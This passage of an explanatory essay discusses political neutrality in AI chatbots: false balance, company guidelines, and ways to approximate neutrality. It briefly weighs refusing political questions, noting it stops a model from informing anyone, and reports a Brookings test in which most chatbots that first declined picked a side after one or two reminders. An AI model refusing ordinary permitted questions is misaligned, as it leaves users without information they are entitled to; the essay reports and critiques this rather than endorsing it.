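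The point about moderate positions is the most fundamental of these, because better data can't remove the problem. Even an answer that recommends nothing must choose which arguments to include and which to put first. Schaul reports a related objection from scholars who think middle positions tend to benefit the stronger side.

Some models can still be less biased than others, and measuring the difference can still be useful. No thermometer is perfectly accurate, but some are much better than others. By this argument, though, no one can justifiably call a model neutral without stating the standard used.

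Suggested ways to approximate neutrality include refusing political questions, presenting all reasonable views and labelling biased answers as non-neutral. Refusing prevents a model from arguing for a side, but also from informing anyone. Presenting all reasonable views is more useful but requires deciding which views qualify. Labelling lets the model take a position, though users may ignore the label or trust the answer less because of it.

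Refusals can also be easy to overcome. When Brookings tested seven chatbots in 2025, most of those that first declined to answer chose an option after one or two reminders to do so. Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were the main exceptions.

### When the evidence is one-sided

The Decoder objects that some right-leaning positions in The Washington Post's test conflict with scientific consensus or universal human rights, so asking a chatbot to argue for them would treat facts or basic rights as matters of opinion. The objection is strongest for factual questions. Most academic economists, for example, reject the claim that tax cuts pay for themselves. An answer that gave one argument for the claim and one against would count as balanced, but a reader could easily conclude that economists are evenly divided.

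Human rights are different because they rest on values as well as evidence. Wide agreement that a right exists is a good reason for a model to mention it, but people who accept the same right often disagree about its limits. A model that treated every appeal to rights as settled would take a side in many ordinary political disputes.

A model can avoid false balance by separating the factual part of a mixed question from the part about values. If asked about a tax cut, it could explain that most economists expect the cut to reduce revenue, then give equal space to people who want lower taxes anyway and people who would rather fund public services.

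The companies' definitions already make exceptions of this kind. Anthropic's guideline on presenting several perspectives applies where there is no consensus. OpenAI counts one-sided coverage as a fault only where more than one view is legitimate. The executive order's truth-seeking principle also calls for acknowledging uncertainty only where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.

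These exceptions reduce the risk of false balance, but someone still has to decide when a consensus exists. Hall told Schaul that most political questions require people to add values to the facts, and people often disagree about which is which.
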